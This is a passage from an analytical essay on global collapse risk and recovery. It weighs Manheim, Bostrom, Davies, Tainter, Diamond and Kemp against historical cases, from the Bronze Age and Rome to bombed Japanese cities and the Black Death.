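People also lose the ability to go back as they scrap the old machines and the workers who knew how to use them retire. No firm spends enough on preventing a general breakdown, because a firm can lose only what it has, however much damage its failure does to others. Manheim adds that moderate spending on safety may even make things worse, because when failures are rarer, people build more on top of the system before they discover what is wrong with it.

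Manheim acknowledges that the hypothesis depends on several assumptions. At least one critical system, such as farming or transport, has to keep trading resilience for efficiency, and its weaknesses have to stay hard to find. The world must not become so rich that backups cost next to nothing. For a worldwide collapse, people must also be unable to return to simpler systems, and the failures must either trigger one another or have a common cause.

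Computer networks look like a counterexample, since they are huge and closely connected yet quite robust. Manheim replies that engineers designed them to be robust, and that such designs protect against the faults the engineers expected. That is fair, but the actual failures he cites are disruptions that came nowhere close to collapse. The car industry survived its paint shortage, and he thinks the risk to farming is probably not critical yet. His point that collapse becomes almost certain in unlimited time is also less striking than it sounds, because the same is true of any constant yearly risk. His more interesting claim is that the risk is growing, but he supports it with plausible mechanisms and no measured trend.

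### What it costs to keep the parts separate

If connection is the problem, an obvious remedy is modular design, in which the parts of a system can disconnect and keep working on their own. Each part can contain several regions. Suppose the ten regions form two independent blocks of five, and each block has a 10 percent chance of failing in a century. The chance of total loss is then 1 percent, compared with 10 percent for the single system. With three independent blocks, it is 0.1 percent.

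Keeping the blocks apart costs something every year, because each needs its own factories and reserves. Suppose the cost is 2 percent of the world's output, which adds up to two years of output over a century. Having two blocks lowers the chance of total loss by nine percentage points, but it also creates an 18 percent chance of losing one half of the world. Separation is worth the cost if the harm from losing the whole world exceeds twice the harm from losing half of it by at least 22 years of output. It probably isn't worth it for a loss that people could repair in a decade, but it looks well worth it for one they could never repair.

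Whoever pays for the reserves is at a disadvantage until they are needed. Davies explains that the pursuit of efficiency removes slack until a system has only what it needs, when it needs it, and then a fairly small disruption can stop it. Programmers face a similar choice. Replacing several pieces of code that do the same job with one shared piece makes a program easier to maintain and likely to have fewer bugs, but any bug left in the shared piece affects everything that uses it.

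Separate blocks also have to differ from each other. If every block plants the same variety of potato, a single disease can destroy the crop in all of them unless the borders stop it. Manheim contrasts engineers' backups, which are usually near copies of the original, with ecosystems, where several different species may do the same job. The separation also cannot be complete, because help has to reach a stricken region, and a ship that brings grain can also bring disease from a neighbouring region.

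### One world authority or many experiments

Modular design does not protect against a danger that any one block can inflict on all the others. Bostrom considers such dangers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball represents a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In one of his scenarios, someone discovers an easy way to make nuclear explosions, which allows small groups or even individuals to destroy cities.

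If each of the ten regions has a 10 percent chance of failing to stop someone from using a black-ball technology, and one use ruins everybody, the chance of total loss is 65 percent. Each additional government raises that chance, because all of them have to succeed. Bostrom therefore sees a strong reason to build up global governance and preventive policing. In his most extreme proposal, everyone on Earth wears a tag that continuously records sound and video, and software scans the recordings for suspicious activity. He presents the risk as one consideration in favour of such powers and doesn't claim that they would be desirable overall.

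Davies objects that a single world order would prevent the experiments that produce technical, social and political solutions. The arithmetic of his argument is the same as Bostrom's. If each of the ten regions has a 10 percent chance of finding the solution to a worldwide problem, and the others can copy it, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one region finds it. An authority that tried only one approach would have a 10 percent chance. Davies thinks the history of Rome and China supports him, though he grants that divided civilizations such as the Maya also collapsed.

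A world authority could pay ten teams to try ten approaches, but it would be less likely to tolerate experiments that threatened its own position. Every region would also be under the same authority, so if it made a grave mistake or a tyrant took control of it, nobody would have a working alternative to copy or another country to flee to. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) gives an example that applies to Bostrom's tags: a totalitarian regime could use surveillance that helps to catch someone engineering a pandemic to identify people to repress.

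Davies has no convincing answer to the black ball. He relies on evidence that local groups can solve cooperation problems among themselves and then link up into larger networks. That may work for sharing water or fish, where a few cheats do limited harm, but it is little reassurance if a single cheat can kill everyone. His case is much stronger for the kind of breakdown Manheim describes, in which nobody intends any harm. Manheim thinks global governance could also help there, but that policing people or making their motives more alike would not. He would rather see investment in technologies that make systems more resilient.

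The two remedies can often be combined. Governments could agree to ban one class of weapon everywhere and still run their farms, banks and power grids in different ways, and Davies wants more integration in some respects and more decentralization in others. The hard cases are technologies where people disagree about whether a failure would stay in the region where it began. Some people will want a few regions to try such a technology because they expect any failure to stay local, while others will regard each trial as a risk to the whole world.

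## What historians conclude from past collapses

In the example of the ten regions, separate regions last because the survivors rebuild any that fail. Historians can check how far neighbours have done this, since other societies survived in most of the collapses they study. For pre-industrial times alone, Diamond lists Angkor, Great Zimbabwe, the lowland Maya, the Anasazi of the American Southwest and several Polynesian islands, among others. In the most extreme cases, people disappeared completely from a large area.

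### Who escaped, and what they supplied

Around 1200 BC, kingdoms and empires in the eastern Mediterranean and the Near East began to collapse. Davies describes large migrations, invasions by a little-understood group called the Sea Peoples, and the breakdown of trade between these lands. Most archaeologists think the societies were already under strain. The societies also relied on each other for food and for tin, which they needed to make bronze, and Jehn (2025) argues in *The people's history of collapse* that most of them could not cope once that trade stopped.

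Palace clerks in Greece kept accounts in a script now called Linear B. When the palaces fell, nobody needed the script, and people stopped writing. Centuries later, the Greeks learned to write again with an alphabet adapted from the Phoenicians, whose trading cities on the coast of modern Lebanon had come through the crisis much better. A society can easily lose a skill that only a few specialists have. Kemp (2025) notes in *Goliath's Curse* that the first writer was probably an accountant, and that the earliest writing consisted of tax records, official documents and propaganda.

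The Greeks had lost writing and regained it from the Phoenicians, who gave up nothing in the process. But the alphabet reached the Greeks as a by-product of trade, centuries too late to help the people who had lived through the collapse.

The western half of the Roman Empire broke up into competing kingdoms in under a century, and the population of the city of Rome fell from about one million to 30,000. The western empire had a close, rich neighbour in the eastern half, which was governed from Constantinople and lasted for another thousand years. The eastern emperors' main attempt to restore the West was a war in the sixth century. Their armies retook Italy, but nearly twenty years of fighting devastated much of the country. Most of what survived in the West had persisted there, rather than being restored by the East. Kemp notes that Rome's language and customs lived on under the new Germanic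 rulers.

Outsiders contributed more to recovery in the Middle East. A huge volcanic eruption in AD 536, and two more within a decade, dimmed the sun and cooled the climate. The plague that broke out in 541 then killed 30 to 40 percent of people in the eastern Mediterranean and the Middle East, by most estimates. Over the next century the Sasanian Empire in Iran collapsed completely and the eastern Roman Empire nearly did. Davies credits the Arabs with reviving the region's complex societies, but they conquered those societies first.

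A collapsed civilization sometimes fails to recover even when a neighbouring region is unaffected. The Maya abandoned nearly all their lowland cities in the 800s and 900s. Diamond suspects drought, because the cities that remained occupied stood beside water. Other Maya built a simpler successor further north in Yucatán, but the Classic civilization never revived, even though people who shared much of its culture lived within reach. Ronald Wright groups Rome with the Maya because both failed in their heartlands but left populations that survived. He thinks Sumer and Easter Island, by contrast, ruined land that could not regenerate.

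Sometimes nobody wants the old society back. Cahokia, near modern St. Louis, had 10,000 to 15,000 inhabitants at its height about a thousand years ago, and its rulers sacrificed many people. It lost half its population within fifty years, and just over a century later people had left the city and a large area around it. Much of the wider culture lived on in other Native American communities, but they did not rebuild the city. Kemp reports that they have no stories about it and suspects that they chose to forget it.

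In Diamond's smallest example, no help could arrive. Polynesians had settled Mangareva, Pitcairn and Henderson, three islands in the south-eastern Pacific. Henderson had no big trees, and its people depended on the other two islands for timber and marriage partners. In the OER Project's *Collapse*, a short teaching video, Diamond says that Mangareva's decline may have caused Pitcairn's collapse, and that the loss of Pitcairn certainly caused Henderson's. About fifty people survived on Henderson for perhaps a century, without timber to build canoes and leave, and then died out.

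Nearly the whole world was unaffected at the time, but the islanders could get no help from it because they could neither reach it nor send word. They faced on a small scale what the joined system would face if every region needed a part that only one of them made. Their case is weak evidence about large populations, however, because a group of fifty can die out through bad luck with births and illness, even on an island with plenty of trees.

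### A world with no room to collapse

Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) draws the best-known conclusion about the modern world from cases like these. He explains collapse mainly in economic terms. People solve problems by making their society more complex, for example by adding officials, soldiers and managers. The first additions are well worth their cost, but later ones bring less and less benefit, until people would be better off without them. A drought or an invasion that the society would once have survived can then bring it down.

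Tainter thought that societies had collapsed only in a power vacuum, where a complex society, or a group of roughly equal ones, had only simpler neighbours. A weakened society with a strong neighbour does not collapse, because the neighbour takes it over. By the 1980s, complex states covered all but the most desolate parts of the Earth, so he saw no power vacuum left. He saw three possible outcomes for a failing country: a stronger state absorbs it, a great power or an international lender supports it, or its own people keep supporting it despite getting back less than they put in.

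A country also can't just choose to become less complex, because its rivals could then dominate it. Such rivalries used to end in one of two ways. Either one competitor conquered the others, as Rome and the Chinese state of Qin did, or all of them collapsed together, which is how Tainter explained the fall of the Mycenaeans and the Maya. He concluded that collapse, if it comes again, "will this time be global". He left nuclear war out of his argument because he considered it guesswork. He did not think collapse was imminent, because rivalry forces states to maintain their complexity, and he wanted governments to use the time to find an abundant new source of energy.

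The claim that single countries no longer collapse has some support. In *Goliath's Curse* (Peace Magazine, 2026), a review of Kemp's book, Stephen Harold Riggins repeats the book's count that fifty of the 202 states that existed in 1816 have since disappeared, thirty-five of them violently. One was Hawaii, which the United States annexed, much as Tainter would expect. Jehn thinks that arguably no state has collapsed permanently since the colonial period. States that fail usually have a new government within a few years because other states support them, often partly for profit.

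Events soon after Tainter's book appeared only partly fit his theory. East Germany joined West Germany in 1990, as his theory would suggest, but the Soviet Union broke up the next year and no rival absorbed it. Somalia lost its central government in 1991. Diamond recalls that American secretaries of state used to joke about which country mattered least to the United States, and answered Somalia or Afghanistan. American troops later went to both. This is good evidence that a distant failure now draws in outsiders, but no foreign state took over Somalia or restored its government, and a decade later the country still had none.

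Even if single countries could no longer collapse alone, the next collapse would not have to be global. The states that support others might have enough money to support only some of them, so one continent could fail while another stayed rich. Tainter's conclusion requires the leading powers to exhaust themselves at about the same time. That is possible if they are locked in an arms race, but he argues for it by analogy with the Mycenaeans and the Maya, whose rival cities were close together and shared a climate. Davies finds a more hopeful argument in Tainter's book, that in a world full of complex societies the less damaged ones will restore the others, as he thinks the United States did in the twentieth century.

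### From several economies to one

Davies's own argument is about trade and uses the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein's idea of a "world economy", an area so closely connected by trade, investment and migration that it works as a single division of labour. For most of history, several of these existed at once. They widened as merchants travelled further and deepened as a larger share of ordinary production came to depend on distant suppliers. By the early third century, most goods that people used in the Roman Empire, including basics such as pottery and olive oil, came from one empire-wide system. When the trade ended, many regions had to change what they produced and how. Jehn thinks this made the fall of Rome worse for ordinary people than most other collapses.

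Long-distance trade alone does not make the world one economy. Spanish galleons linked America, Asia and Europe in the sixteenth century, but in the seventeenth most people still lived mainly on what their own area produced, so a crisis in China did not have to spread to France. Davies examines whether the world was one economy during the main periods of worldwide trouble.

| Period | What happened | Davies's judgement |
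|---|---|---|
| Third century | Civil war and inflation in Rome; the Han, Parthian and Kushan empires fell | Separate crises at the same time |
| Fourteenth century | Famine in Europe, plague across Eurasia; the Mongol dynasty in China fell | Separate crises at the same time |
| Seventeenth century | Revolts and revolutions, above all in Europe and China | Separate, but closer to a single crisis |
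| About 1770 to 1830 | Revolutions around the Atlantic; famine and uprisings in Asia | A borderline case |
| 1914 to 1945 | Two world wars and the Great Depression | The first truly global crisis |

A worldwide financial market existed by the 1870s, and the panic of 1873 was the first to affect all of it. In the 1930s, the Depression did more harm in China, India and parts of Africa than in the United States. No government could end the crisis alone, and many made it worse by partly withdrawing from world trade to protect their own countries, which also encouraged wars over resources, including those Japan fought.

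Davies argues that integration makes crises rarer but worse, and he cites wars and financial panics as evidence. Great powers fight each other less often than they used to, but their wars are far more destructive. Financial panics once came about every ten years and did little lasting harm, while recent ones are less frequent and more damaging. The pattern is plausible, and it matches the arithmetic of joining regions together. But Davies gives no counts, and two world wars and a few financial crashes are few events from which to infer a trend. Wars also became deadlier because people invented deadlier weapons, which they might have done in a less connected world too.

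Some historians think that the world had global crises long before 1914. Geoffrey Parker, whose views Davies reports, argues that the upheavals of the seventeenth century had a common cause, a cold period called the Little Ice Age. Bad weather hurt all the large states of Europe and Asia in similar ways because they all depended on farming. Davies accepts the common cause but argues that the crises were separate, because events in one civilization did little to worsen the trouble in another.

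That distinction helps explain how a crisis spreads, but it is less useful than Parker's view for judging whether anyone can send help. If the same cold summer ruins the harvest in ten countries, none of them has grain to spare, however little they trade with each other.

The early crises also contain the best historical evidence against the recovery claim. While Rome was fighting its civil wars in the third century, the other big states of Eurasia were all in serious trouble, so none was well placed to rescue it. Rome's wars still ended in 284, and China was reunited in 280, though not for long. Both empires recovered largely by their own efforts, partly because most of their people were farmers who still had their fields and skills, so rulers had something to tax as soon as they could restore order.

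The crisis of 1914 to 1945 counts against the recovery claim in another way. Davies writes that no part of the world escapes a global crisis, yet he also names the United States as the power that restored the others. Both can be true because a crisis can reach every country without harming them all equally. The United States suffered badly in the Depression and sent millions of soldiers abroad, but very little of the fighting reached its own territory, so its factories were intact when it helped pay for reconstruction. This first global crisis left one region able to rescue others partly because of geography and the weapons then available, so the same may not be true of a nuclear war or a pandemic.

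### Learning from someone else's mistakes

Like Davies, Diamond worries that trouble in one society will spread to others, but he is more hopeful that people can learn from other societies' failures. In *Cocooned by privilege but driving on the edge* (2005), he writes that nobody elsewhere noticed when Easter Island's society collapsed, but today a country cannot collapse without affecting others, so the risk is now global decline. The islanders also could not know what would follow when they cut down their last palm tree. They had no newspapers or satellites through which to learn about deforestation in Japan at about the same time. People today can see ruined land in Afghanistan and learn from archaeologists about disasters centuries ago. Diamond thinks no earlier society could learn from places and times so remote from its own.

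People who know how forests disappeared in one country can protect them in another, which is a fair answer to part of the learning claim. The answer is much weaker for a technology without precedents, because archaeologists cannot study any earlier society that misused it.

Knowledge also has to reach somebody who will act on it, and Diamond's other examples suggest that it may not. He thinks the Maya kings let their land deteriorate because they lived on taxes and had their food brought to them. They did not notice that commoners were slowly starving, and their privilege meant only that they would starve last. He sees something similar in modern Los Angeles, where rich people live behind guarded gates with private schools, pensions and health insurance. On his account, the evidence was all around the Maya, so better information alone would not have saved them.

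Diamond's most famous case, Easter Island, is now in doubt. In *Easter's End*, he wrote that the islanders destroyed their forest in a few centuries, drove their plants and animals to extinction and fell into chaos and cannibalism. Wismayer writes in *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile of Kemp, that researchers have since debunked this account. If so, the case may support nearly the opposite lesson, because a few thousand people on one of the most isolated islands in the world would have lost their trees and carried on without outside help.

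Diamond is optimistic because people can learn from the past, but his readers may have spent years learning from a collapse on Easter Island that did not happen. They would have remembered it because it made such a good warning. Doubts about Easter Island do not count against the evidence for the collapses on Pitcairn and Henderson.

### Whether ordinary people lose

Many historians and archaeologists now prefer the word "transformation" to "collapse". Kemp agrees that the change could differ greatly from place to place. He imagines a woman born in Roman Britain in 360, in a prosperous market town where people spoke Latin and paid with coins. By sixty, she would have been living in a country with no large towns, currency or Roman officials. An aristocrat in southern France at the same time would mainly have noticed that he paid his taxes to somebody else.

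Parts of a society also fail at different speeds. In Jehn's summary, governments often fell within years or decades and economies within a century, while population and the ways people kept and shared information changed over several centuries, and some cultural features never disappeared. For example, about ten million people still speak Quechua, the language of the Incas.

Kemp goes further and argues that collapse was often good for the people at the bottom. He calls a large hierarchy sustained by force a "Goliath", and he thinks most early states resembled protection rackets. Archaeologists have found richer and more numerous graves among people outside the elite after the Old Kingdom of Egypt broke up, around 2181 BC. A provincial governor claimed in his tomb inscription that people in Upper Egypt were eating their own children, but archaeologists have found little sign of mass starvation.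 The writer of a famous lament from a later period complains that the poor now own tombs and beds and that servants speak freely.

Kemp's modern example is Somalia. Ten years after Mohamed Siad Barre's dictatorship fell in 1991, deaths in childbirth were down by 30 percent, infant mortality by 24 percent and extreme poverty by almost 20 percent. Most measures had also improved relative to Kenya, Ethiopia and Djibouti, which makes it harder to attribute the gains to regional progress. Schooling and literacy got worse, and Kemp thinks this was mainly because Western donors stopped supporting education.

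These striking figures concern the end of one unusually brutal government while the rest of the world kept working. Somalis could still buy food and medicine produced abroad. A worldwide collapse would stop that trade along with the dictatorship, so the Somali case does not show how ordinary people would fare in one.

The ancient evidence for Kemp's view also has problems. Skeletons suggest that people were taller and healthier after some collapses, and Jehn infers that they kept more of their food once rulers stopped taking it. Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk studied Roman remains and also found that people were shorter when the empire was most populous, but other evidence, including diet, pointed to greater prosperity at that time. They attribute the shorter heights to disease, which spreads more easily where people live close together and trade widely. People may therefore have grown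 taller after the fall of Rome because so many others had died or left the towns, and that gain in height would hardly make up for the deaths. Rich Romans also tended to cremate their dead, so the skeletons may come disproportionately from the poor.

In a 2023 lecture, the NDIAS *EHUM Talk*, Kemp claimed that collapse had usually been good for most people. His later book is more careful. It says that many people benefited from many collapses, but it also describes lost trade, more violence, mass displacement and large-scale death. That position is easier to defend, and it is enough to refute the idea that the fall of a state always leaves people in misery.

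### Why the next collapse might be worse

In both the lecture and the book, Kemp expects the future to be much worse than the past, partly because of weapons and the climate. The world has around 10,000 nuclear warheads, so states that break up violently could do more damage than any Roman army. He also says that the climate is warming ten times as fast as it did before the worst known mass extinction.

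His more interesting reasons concern how people live. Collapse used to hit cities far harder than the countryside. Even at Rome's height, about 90 percent of its people were farmers, who could lose their government but keep their fields, and might welcome the end of taxes. More than half of humanity now lives in cities. If the government, banks and road network failed, city residents would also lose their food supply. The average European now uses about 230,000 calories of energy a day in all forms, nearly sixty times as much as an Ice Age hunter-gatherer. About two-thirds of the energy in the world's food comes from wheat, rice and maize.

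Jehn adds, much as Manheim does, that there is no easy way back to a simpler economy. Many factories hold less than a month's stock of critical parts. When floods hit Thailand in 2011, hard drives and other goods soon ran short, and factories on several continents had to close. Like the car industry's paint shortage, this disruption spread without ending in collapse. Davies expects a global collapse to be permanent for a different reason, the loss of easily mined fuels and ores.

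Riggins notices a weak point in Kemp's argument. Kemp justifies studying the past by writing that the modern world is simply an intensification of it, but he then argues that the next collapse will differ from earlier ones. The two claims are partly compatible, since cities, hierarchies and dependence on grain are all old but have grown much larger. But if the differences in scale are big enough to make collapse a disaster for most people, when it used to be a relief for many, then old collapses are a poor guide to the next one. They may still help explain why societies become fragile. The expectation that a global collapse would be worse rests mostly on what researchers know about the present.

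### What a comparison of chosen cases cannot prove

Kemp criticises popular books on collapse for choosing convenient examples. Of the five historical cases he lists from Diamond's book *Collapse*, he counts four as small, isolated communities and three as islands. He prefers the Late Bronze Age, which he calls a small-scale version of today's world, with many different states linked by trade and diplomacy. That seems a better match, but it has the same problem, because anyone who chooses the Bronze Age for its trade between states has already assumed that trade links matter most.

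If strong neighbours take over a failing society before it collapses, as Tainter's theory suggests, then successful rescues seldom appear in lists of collapses. Historians who look only at those lists will find few cases of effective help and may conclude that neighbours do little to prevent collapse.

One remedy is to use bigger samples, as Kemp did with Mortality of States (MOROS), a data set covering more than 300 states over 5,000 years. The states lasted 326 years on average, while the largest empires, those over a million square kilometres, averaged 155. According to Wismayer, Kemp also found that a state's risk of ending rises over its first 200 years and then stays high. If the risk were the same every year, these averages would correspond to a yearly chance of ending of about 0.3 percent for the average state and 0.6 percent for the largest empires.

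Applying these rates to the whole world would be a mistake. Most of the states ended without a societal collapse, for instance because a neighbour conquered them or a new dynasty took power. A list of lifespans also omits who was spared and how long recovery took. The abstract of Kemp's chapter, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, lists the causes and consequences of collapse as details still to be added. Until somebody records them for hundreds of cases, nobody can calculate how much an unaffected neighbour improves the chance of recovery.

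The two halves of the Roman Empire are not a fair comparison because they differed in wealth, geography and enemies, so historians cannot attribute the survival of the East to any single advantage. The archaeological evidence is also uneven, since palaces are easier to find than huts and people who leave a city to farm leave few traces. For some collapses, including those of the Maya and the western Romans, it is hard to tell how many people died and how many moved away, and therefore how much these societies had to recover from.

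A few cases can still refute a general claim. The recoveries of the third century show that a society can sometimes restore itself while its most powerful neighbours are also in crisis, and the Maya lowlands show that nearby survivors do not ensure that anyone rebuilds. But the cases cannot be used to calculate how often worldwide collapse happens, because it has never happened. In his video, Diamond puts the chance of a global collapse at 49 percent and tells viewers to come back in 2050 for the answer. Riggins reports Kemp's range as 20 to 50 percent before 2100. With no earlier worldwide collapses to count, both estimates must rest on judgements about how today's world differs from the societies that fell.

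## What measured recoveries from disasters show

Later disasters are much better documented than the ancient collapses. Censuses, bombing surveys and tax records show that people sometimes rebuild remarkably fast. But in nearly every case most of the country, or at least most of the world, was still functioning, so the measured speed of recovery reflects the effect of any outside help.

In an encyclopedia article for the economics website Econlib, Jack Hirshleifer, an American economist who studied disaster recovery during the Cold War, distinguishes community-wide disasters, such as floods, tornadoes and bombing raids, from society-wide ones, such as widespread famine or total defeat in war. He reports that a damaged community almost always receives support from the surrounding society, but this support may fail when the disaster is society-wide. He also reports that most survivors cooperate.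 After the Anchorage earthquake of 1964, for example, supermarkets kept the prices of necessities low and customers limited what they bought. There are exceptions, such as the looting during New York's blackout of 1977.

### Bombed cities

In July and August 1943, Allied fire-bombing destroyed about half the buildings in Hamburg and killed 40,000 people, less than 3 percent of those at risk. Main-line trains were running again within a few days, and the central bank reopened on the seventh day. The city regained 80 percent of its former productivity within a few months, according to an American bombing survey that Hirshleifer cites.

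Hamburg recovered with far fewer people to look after. About half the survivors left. Some 300,000 of them came back, but around 500,000 moved permanently to other parts of Germany. If the rest of the country had been in ruins too, Hamburg would have had to feed and house those 500,000 people itself. It would probably still have recovered, since nearly all its workers were alive, but one city's figures are not enough to tell how much longer that would have taken.

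Davis and Weinstein studied a much larger sample in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002): 303 Japanese cities that had more than 30,000 inhabitants in 1925. Allied bombing of 66 Japanese cities during the Second World War destroyed almost half their buildings and two-thirds of their productive capacity, and killed 300,000 people.

Davis and Weinstein tested whether the bombing had permanently changed the cities' relative sizes. They measured each city's share of the population and assumed that a fraction ρ of any shock to that share remains in the next period. If ρ is 1, the change is permanent, and if ρ is 0, it has disappeared. To estimate ρ, they compared each city's growth between 1947 and 1960 with the part of its growth between 1940 and 1947 that deaths and destroyed buildings could explain. The slope of this relationship, which equals ρ − 1, was −1.05. This makes ρ about zero, so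 the typical city had returned to its old relative size within 15 years of the war.

Some of the bombed cities had been growing quickly before the war, so a return to their old size would still have left them smaller than if that growth had continued. After allowing for earlier growth, Davis and Weinstein found that bombed cities had recovered about three-quarters of their losses by 1960 and all of them by 1965.

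Government money for rebuilding explains very little of this growth. In the cities that suffered the heaviest destruction, including Tokyo and Hiroshima, it accounted for less than one percentage point of total growth of between 55 and 96 percent from 1947 to 1960. This does not show that cities can recover without help, because the figure covers only the money that the Japanese and American governments set aside for repairing war damage in particular places. It leaves out most food aid, income support and industrial subsidies, which went to people wherever they lived. It also leaves out the benefit of having undamaged cities elsewhere in Japan. About 80 percent of the cities in the sample, with 37 percent of the urban population, came through the bombing virtually untouched.

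Another limitation is that the study measures each city's share of Japan's population. If the bombing had halved the population of every place in Japan, no city's share would have changed, and there would have been no recovery to measure. The result shows how people spread themselves across a country after part of it has been destroyed, but not whether a country would recover if every part were destroyed.

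In most of the cities, recovery mainly meant that people came home. Among the 144 cities with any deaths, the average loss was only 1 percent of residents. In Hiroshima, the atomic bomb killed at least 20 percent, and many Japanese people feared radiation and discriminated against survivors. Davis and Weinstein point out that returning residents could not have replaced so many people. Hiroshima still returned to its pre-war growth trend, slightly later than other cities, and newcomers from the rest of Japan probably made up much of the loss.

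Detailed records from within Hiroshima show that the destroyed city centre had regained its population density five years after the bomb (Yamagishi 2023). *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a paper on the same recovery, reports that the centre was again the main hub of economic activity by then, and that the observed advantages of its location do not explain why. In Yamagishi's model, the recovery required both the benefits of living and working near many others and the expectation that the centre would recover. If enough people expect a place to revive, they move there and it does. People in Hiroshima had good reason for confidence because they could see other cities that were still working. Survivors of a worldwide disaster would have less reason, and if each waited for others to move first, a place might stay empty even though it could support them.

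Cities regained industry as well as population. Davis and Weinstein (2004) report in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* that a bombed city typically recovered its share of manufacturing and even the specific industries it had before. Tokyo recovered from its firebombing and grew rich, but Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes modest inequalities from the bombing that persisted for decades.

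These studies cannot settle whether the bombed cities would have recovered if the rest of Japan had also been destroyed, since every city in them belonged to a country with working farms and many undamaged towns. Where only 1 percent of residents died, the survivors could probably have rebuilt a good deal, but only with food from elsewhere, because a city cannot grow its own.

### Whole countries

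Germany and Japan come closer to the society-wide disasters that Hirshleifer describes. Both suffered total defeat as well as heavy bombing. Within ten years they were considerable economic powers again, and a decade after that they had in some respects overtaken some of the victors.

American aid paid for part of the reconstruction, but Hirshleifer gives more credit to reforms that let markets set prices again. Both explanations are plausible, and two countries are too few to separate them, especially without an equally damaged country that had the reforms but not the aid. I think most economists would expect Germany and Japan to have recovered without aid, though more slowly, because they still had their engineers and skilled workers. But they could still have traded with an undamaged part of the world, so their recoveries are weak evidence about a disaster that left nobody to trade with.

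In Hirshleifer's account, society-wide collapse usually starts with a breakdown in the exchange of food for manufactured goods. War or inflation makes food scarce in the cities, and the government sets a maximum price to keep people calm. Farmers then sell less food at that price. City people turn to black markets or travel to the countryside to barter, and many eventually stay there. Factories lose their workers and produce fewer of the goods that farmers want. If the government responds by seizing crops, farmers may plant less, leaving less food for everyone.

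After the revolution of 1917, the Bolsheviks tried to run Russia without markets and even without money. Industrial production fell to 20 percent of its pre-war level, and Moscow and Petrograd lost more than half their people in three years. The economy got worse after the Bolsheviks won the civil war, because victory allowed them to close down the private trade that had kept towns supplied. It began to recover almost as soon as they permitted trade again in 1921.

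One country during a civil war is weak evidence for a general theory, and Hirshleifer's enthusiasm for markets may have influenced his choice of example. Still, the Russian case shows that an economy can fail while most of its land and people survive. Counting the factories and fields that remain after a disaster would therefore be a poor way to predict what the survivors will produce.

### From past disasters to nuclear war

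During the Cold War, American analysts wanted to know whether the country could recover from a nuclear attack. Nobody had recovered from one on that scale, so they looked for the most similar cases. Hirshleifer's *Disaster and Recovery* (1963), written for the research organisation RAND, surveyed the economics of major disasters and recoveries in modern times. Hirshleifer notes that some collapses came from threats to property and the breakdown of exchange through money, with no obvious destruction of resources (quoted in DBx, 2021, *Quotation of the Day 3756*).

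In *Economic Recovery*, Hirshleifer (1965) compared the resources that would survive a nuclear war with what the survivors would need. He expected a period of privation but concluded that the historical record "does not justify pessimism" about ultimate recovery.

The conclusion is more cautious than it may sound, because "ultimate" sets no date and a recovery that took a century would fit it. But it also rests on a record in which nearly every stricken place had neighbours that still functioned. By Hirshleifer's own distinction, bombing raids on single cities were community-wide disasters, whereas a war that destroyed most of a country's cities at once would be society-wide. Hamburg and Hiroshima show that people can rebuild a destroyed city when they can draw on the rest of the country.

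An estimate of this kind depends heavily on how much survives in working order. Suppose that output grows by 5 percent a year from the day after the attack. An economy that kept half its output would be back at its old level in 14 years, while one that kept a tenth would need 47 years. Both figures assume that the surviving part can grow without what was destroyed. If the undamaged towns relied on the destroyed cities for fuel, medicines or spare parts, their output would fall before it rose, and it might not rise at all. The assumption that the undamaged towns can manage alone therefore determines much of the estimate. After a worldwide failure there would be no undamaged towns to start from, so an analyst would have to explain where the first food, fuel and machinery would come from.

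Hirshleifer (1966), a second RAND study titled *Disaster and Recovery*, examined the Black Death in western Europe and the century after it. The plague is a better case to study than a single bombed city because it struck nearly every part of the region within a few years.

### Thirty thousand years of downturns

Researchers can also find more cases by going much further back in time. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compared 16 regions over 30,000 years. Most of that time has no written records, so they used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites. A period that left many dated remains probably had more people, or at least more human activity, than one that left few. They fitted a growth curve to each region and counted a "downturn" whenever activity fell significantly below it.

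They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. In about a third, activity fell by more than half. To compare recoveries, Riris and colleagues calculated a score from the level at the start (b), the lowest level (x) and the level when the downturn ended (e):

resilience = 2(b − x) / [(b − x) + (b − e)] − 1

Scores range from 0 for no recovery to 1 for full recovery. A population that falls from 100 to 60 and has climbed back to 90 by the end scores 0.6. The median score was 0.64, which means a typical population had made up about 78 percent of its loss. Regions often suffered another downturn before they had fully recovered from the last.

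Riris and colleagues found that populations with more frequent downturns lost less in each one and recovered better afterwards. Farmers and herders had more frequent downturns than most other groups. The researchers speculate that downturns led people to learn about their land and strengthen the networks through which they passed on that knowledge, but they did not test this explanation.

The measure of downturn frequency has a problem. It divides each downturn's number in its region's sequence by how long that downturn lasted. A region's fifth downturn therefore counts as 100 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 per thousand if it lasted 500, however long the gaps between the five. Short downturns score high and also have less time to become deep, so part of the link between frequency and small losses may come from the arithmetic. Later downturns also score high, and later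 societies differed from earlier ones in many ways besides their experience of downturns.

The sample also leaves out regions with no reported downturns, and a population that died out in its first downturn could not have had a second, so the study mostly describes populations that survived. Radiocarbon dates don't show whether a region's population recovered because local families had more children or because people moved in from neighboring regions. Some of these populations might well have recovered without newcomers, but we cannot identify them from these data.

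Even if frequent trouble makes people better at recovering, a system that has never failed as a whole has had no practice at recovering from total failure. The modern world gets plenty of practice with partial failures, which probably helps somewhat. A company that loses a supplier in a flood, for example, may keep larger stocks afterwards. But people mostly learn from partial failures how to use the parts that still work, such as by finding another supplier abroad, and that skill would be of little use if every supplier had failed.

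### The Black Death

The Black Death is the strongest challenge to the view that a stricken society needs an unaffected region to recover. In October 1347, Genoese merchant ships brought plague from the Crimea to Messina in Sicily. Over the next five years it spread across Europe and the Middle East. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) puts the average death rate at about 40 percent, using records from 274 places. Other scholars estimate up to 60 percent. No government sent aid, and most of the neighbours who might have helped were also losing people to the plague.

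The plague's death rate varied widely by region. About 60 percent of people died in Venice, while Milan was comparatively unscathed. Death rates were 20 to 35 percent in the Low Countries, central Europe and Portugal. There is little evidence that the disease reached India, and historians disagree about China. Even if the plague spared India, India was too far away to help England recover. The less affected parts of Europe mattered more, because people could walk from them to the places where labour was short.

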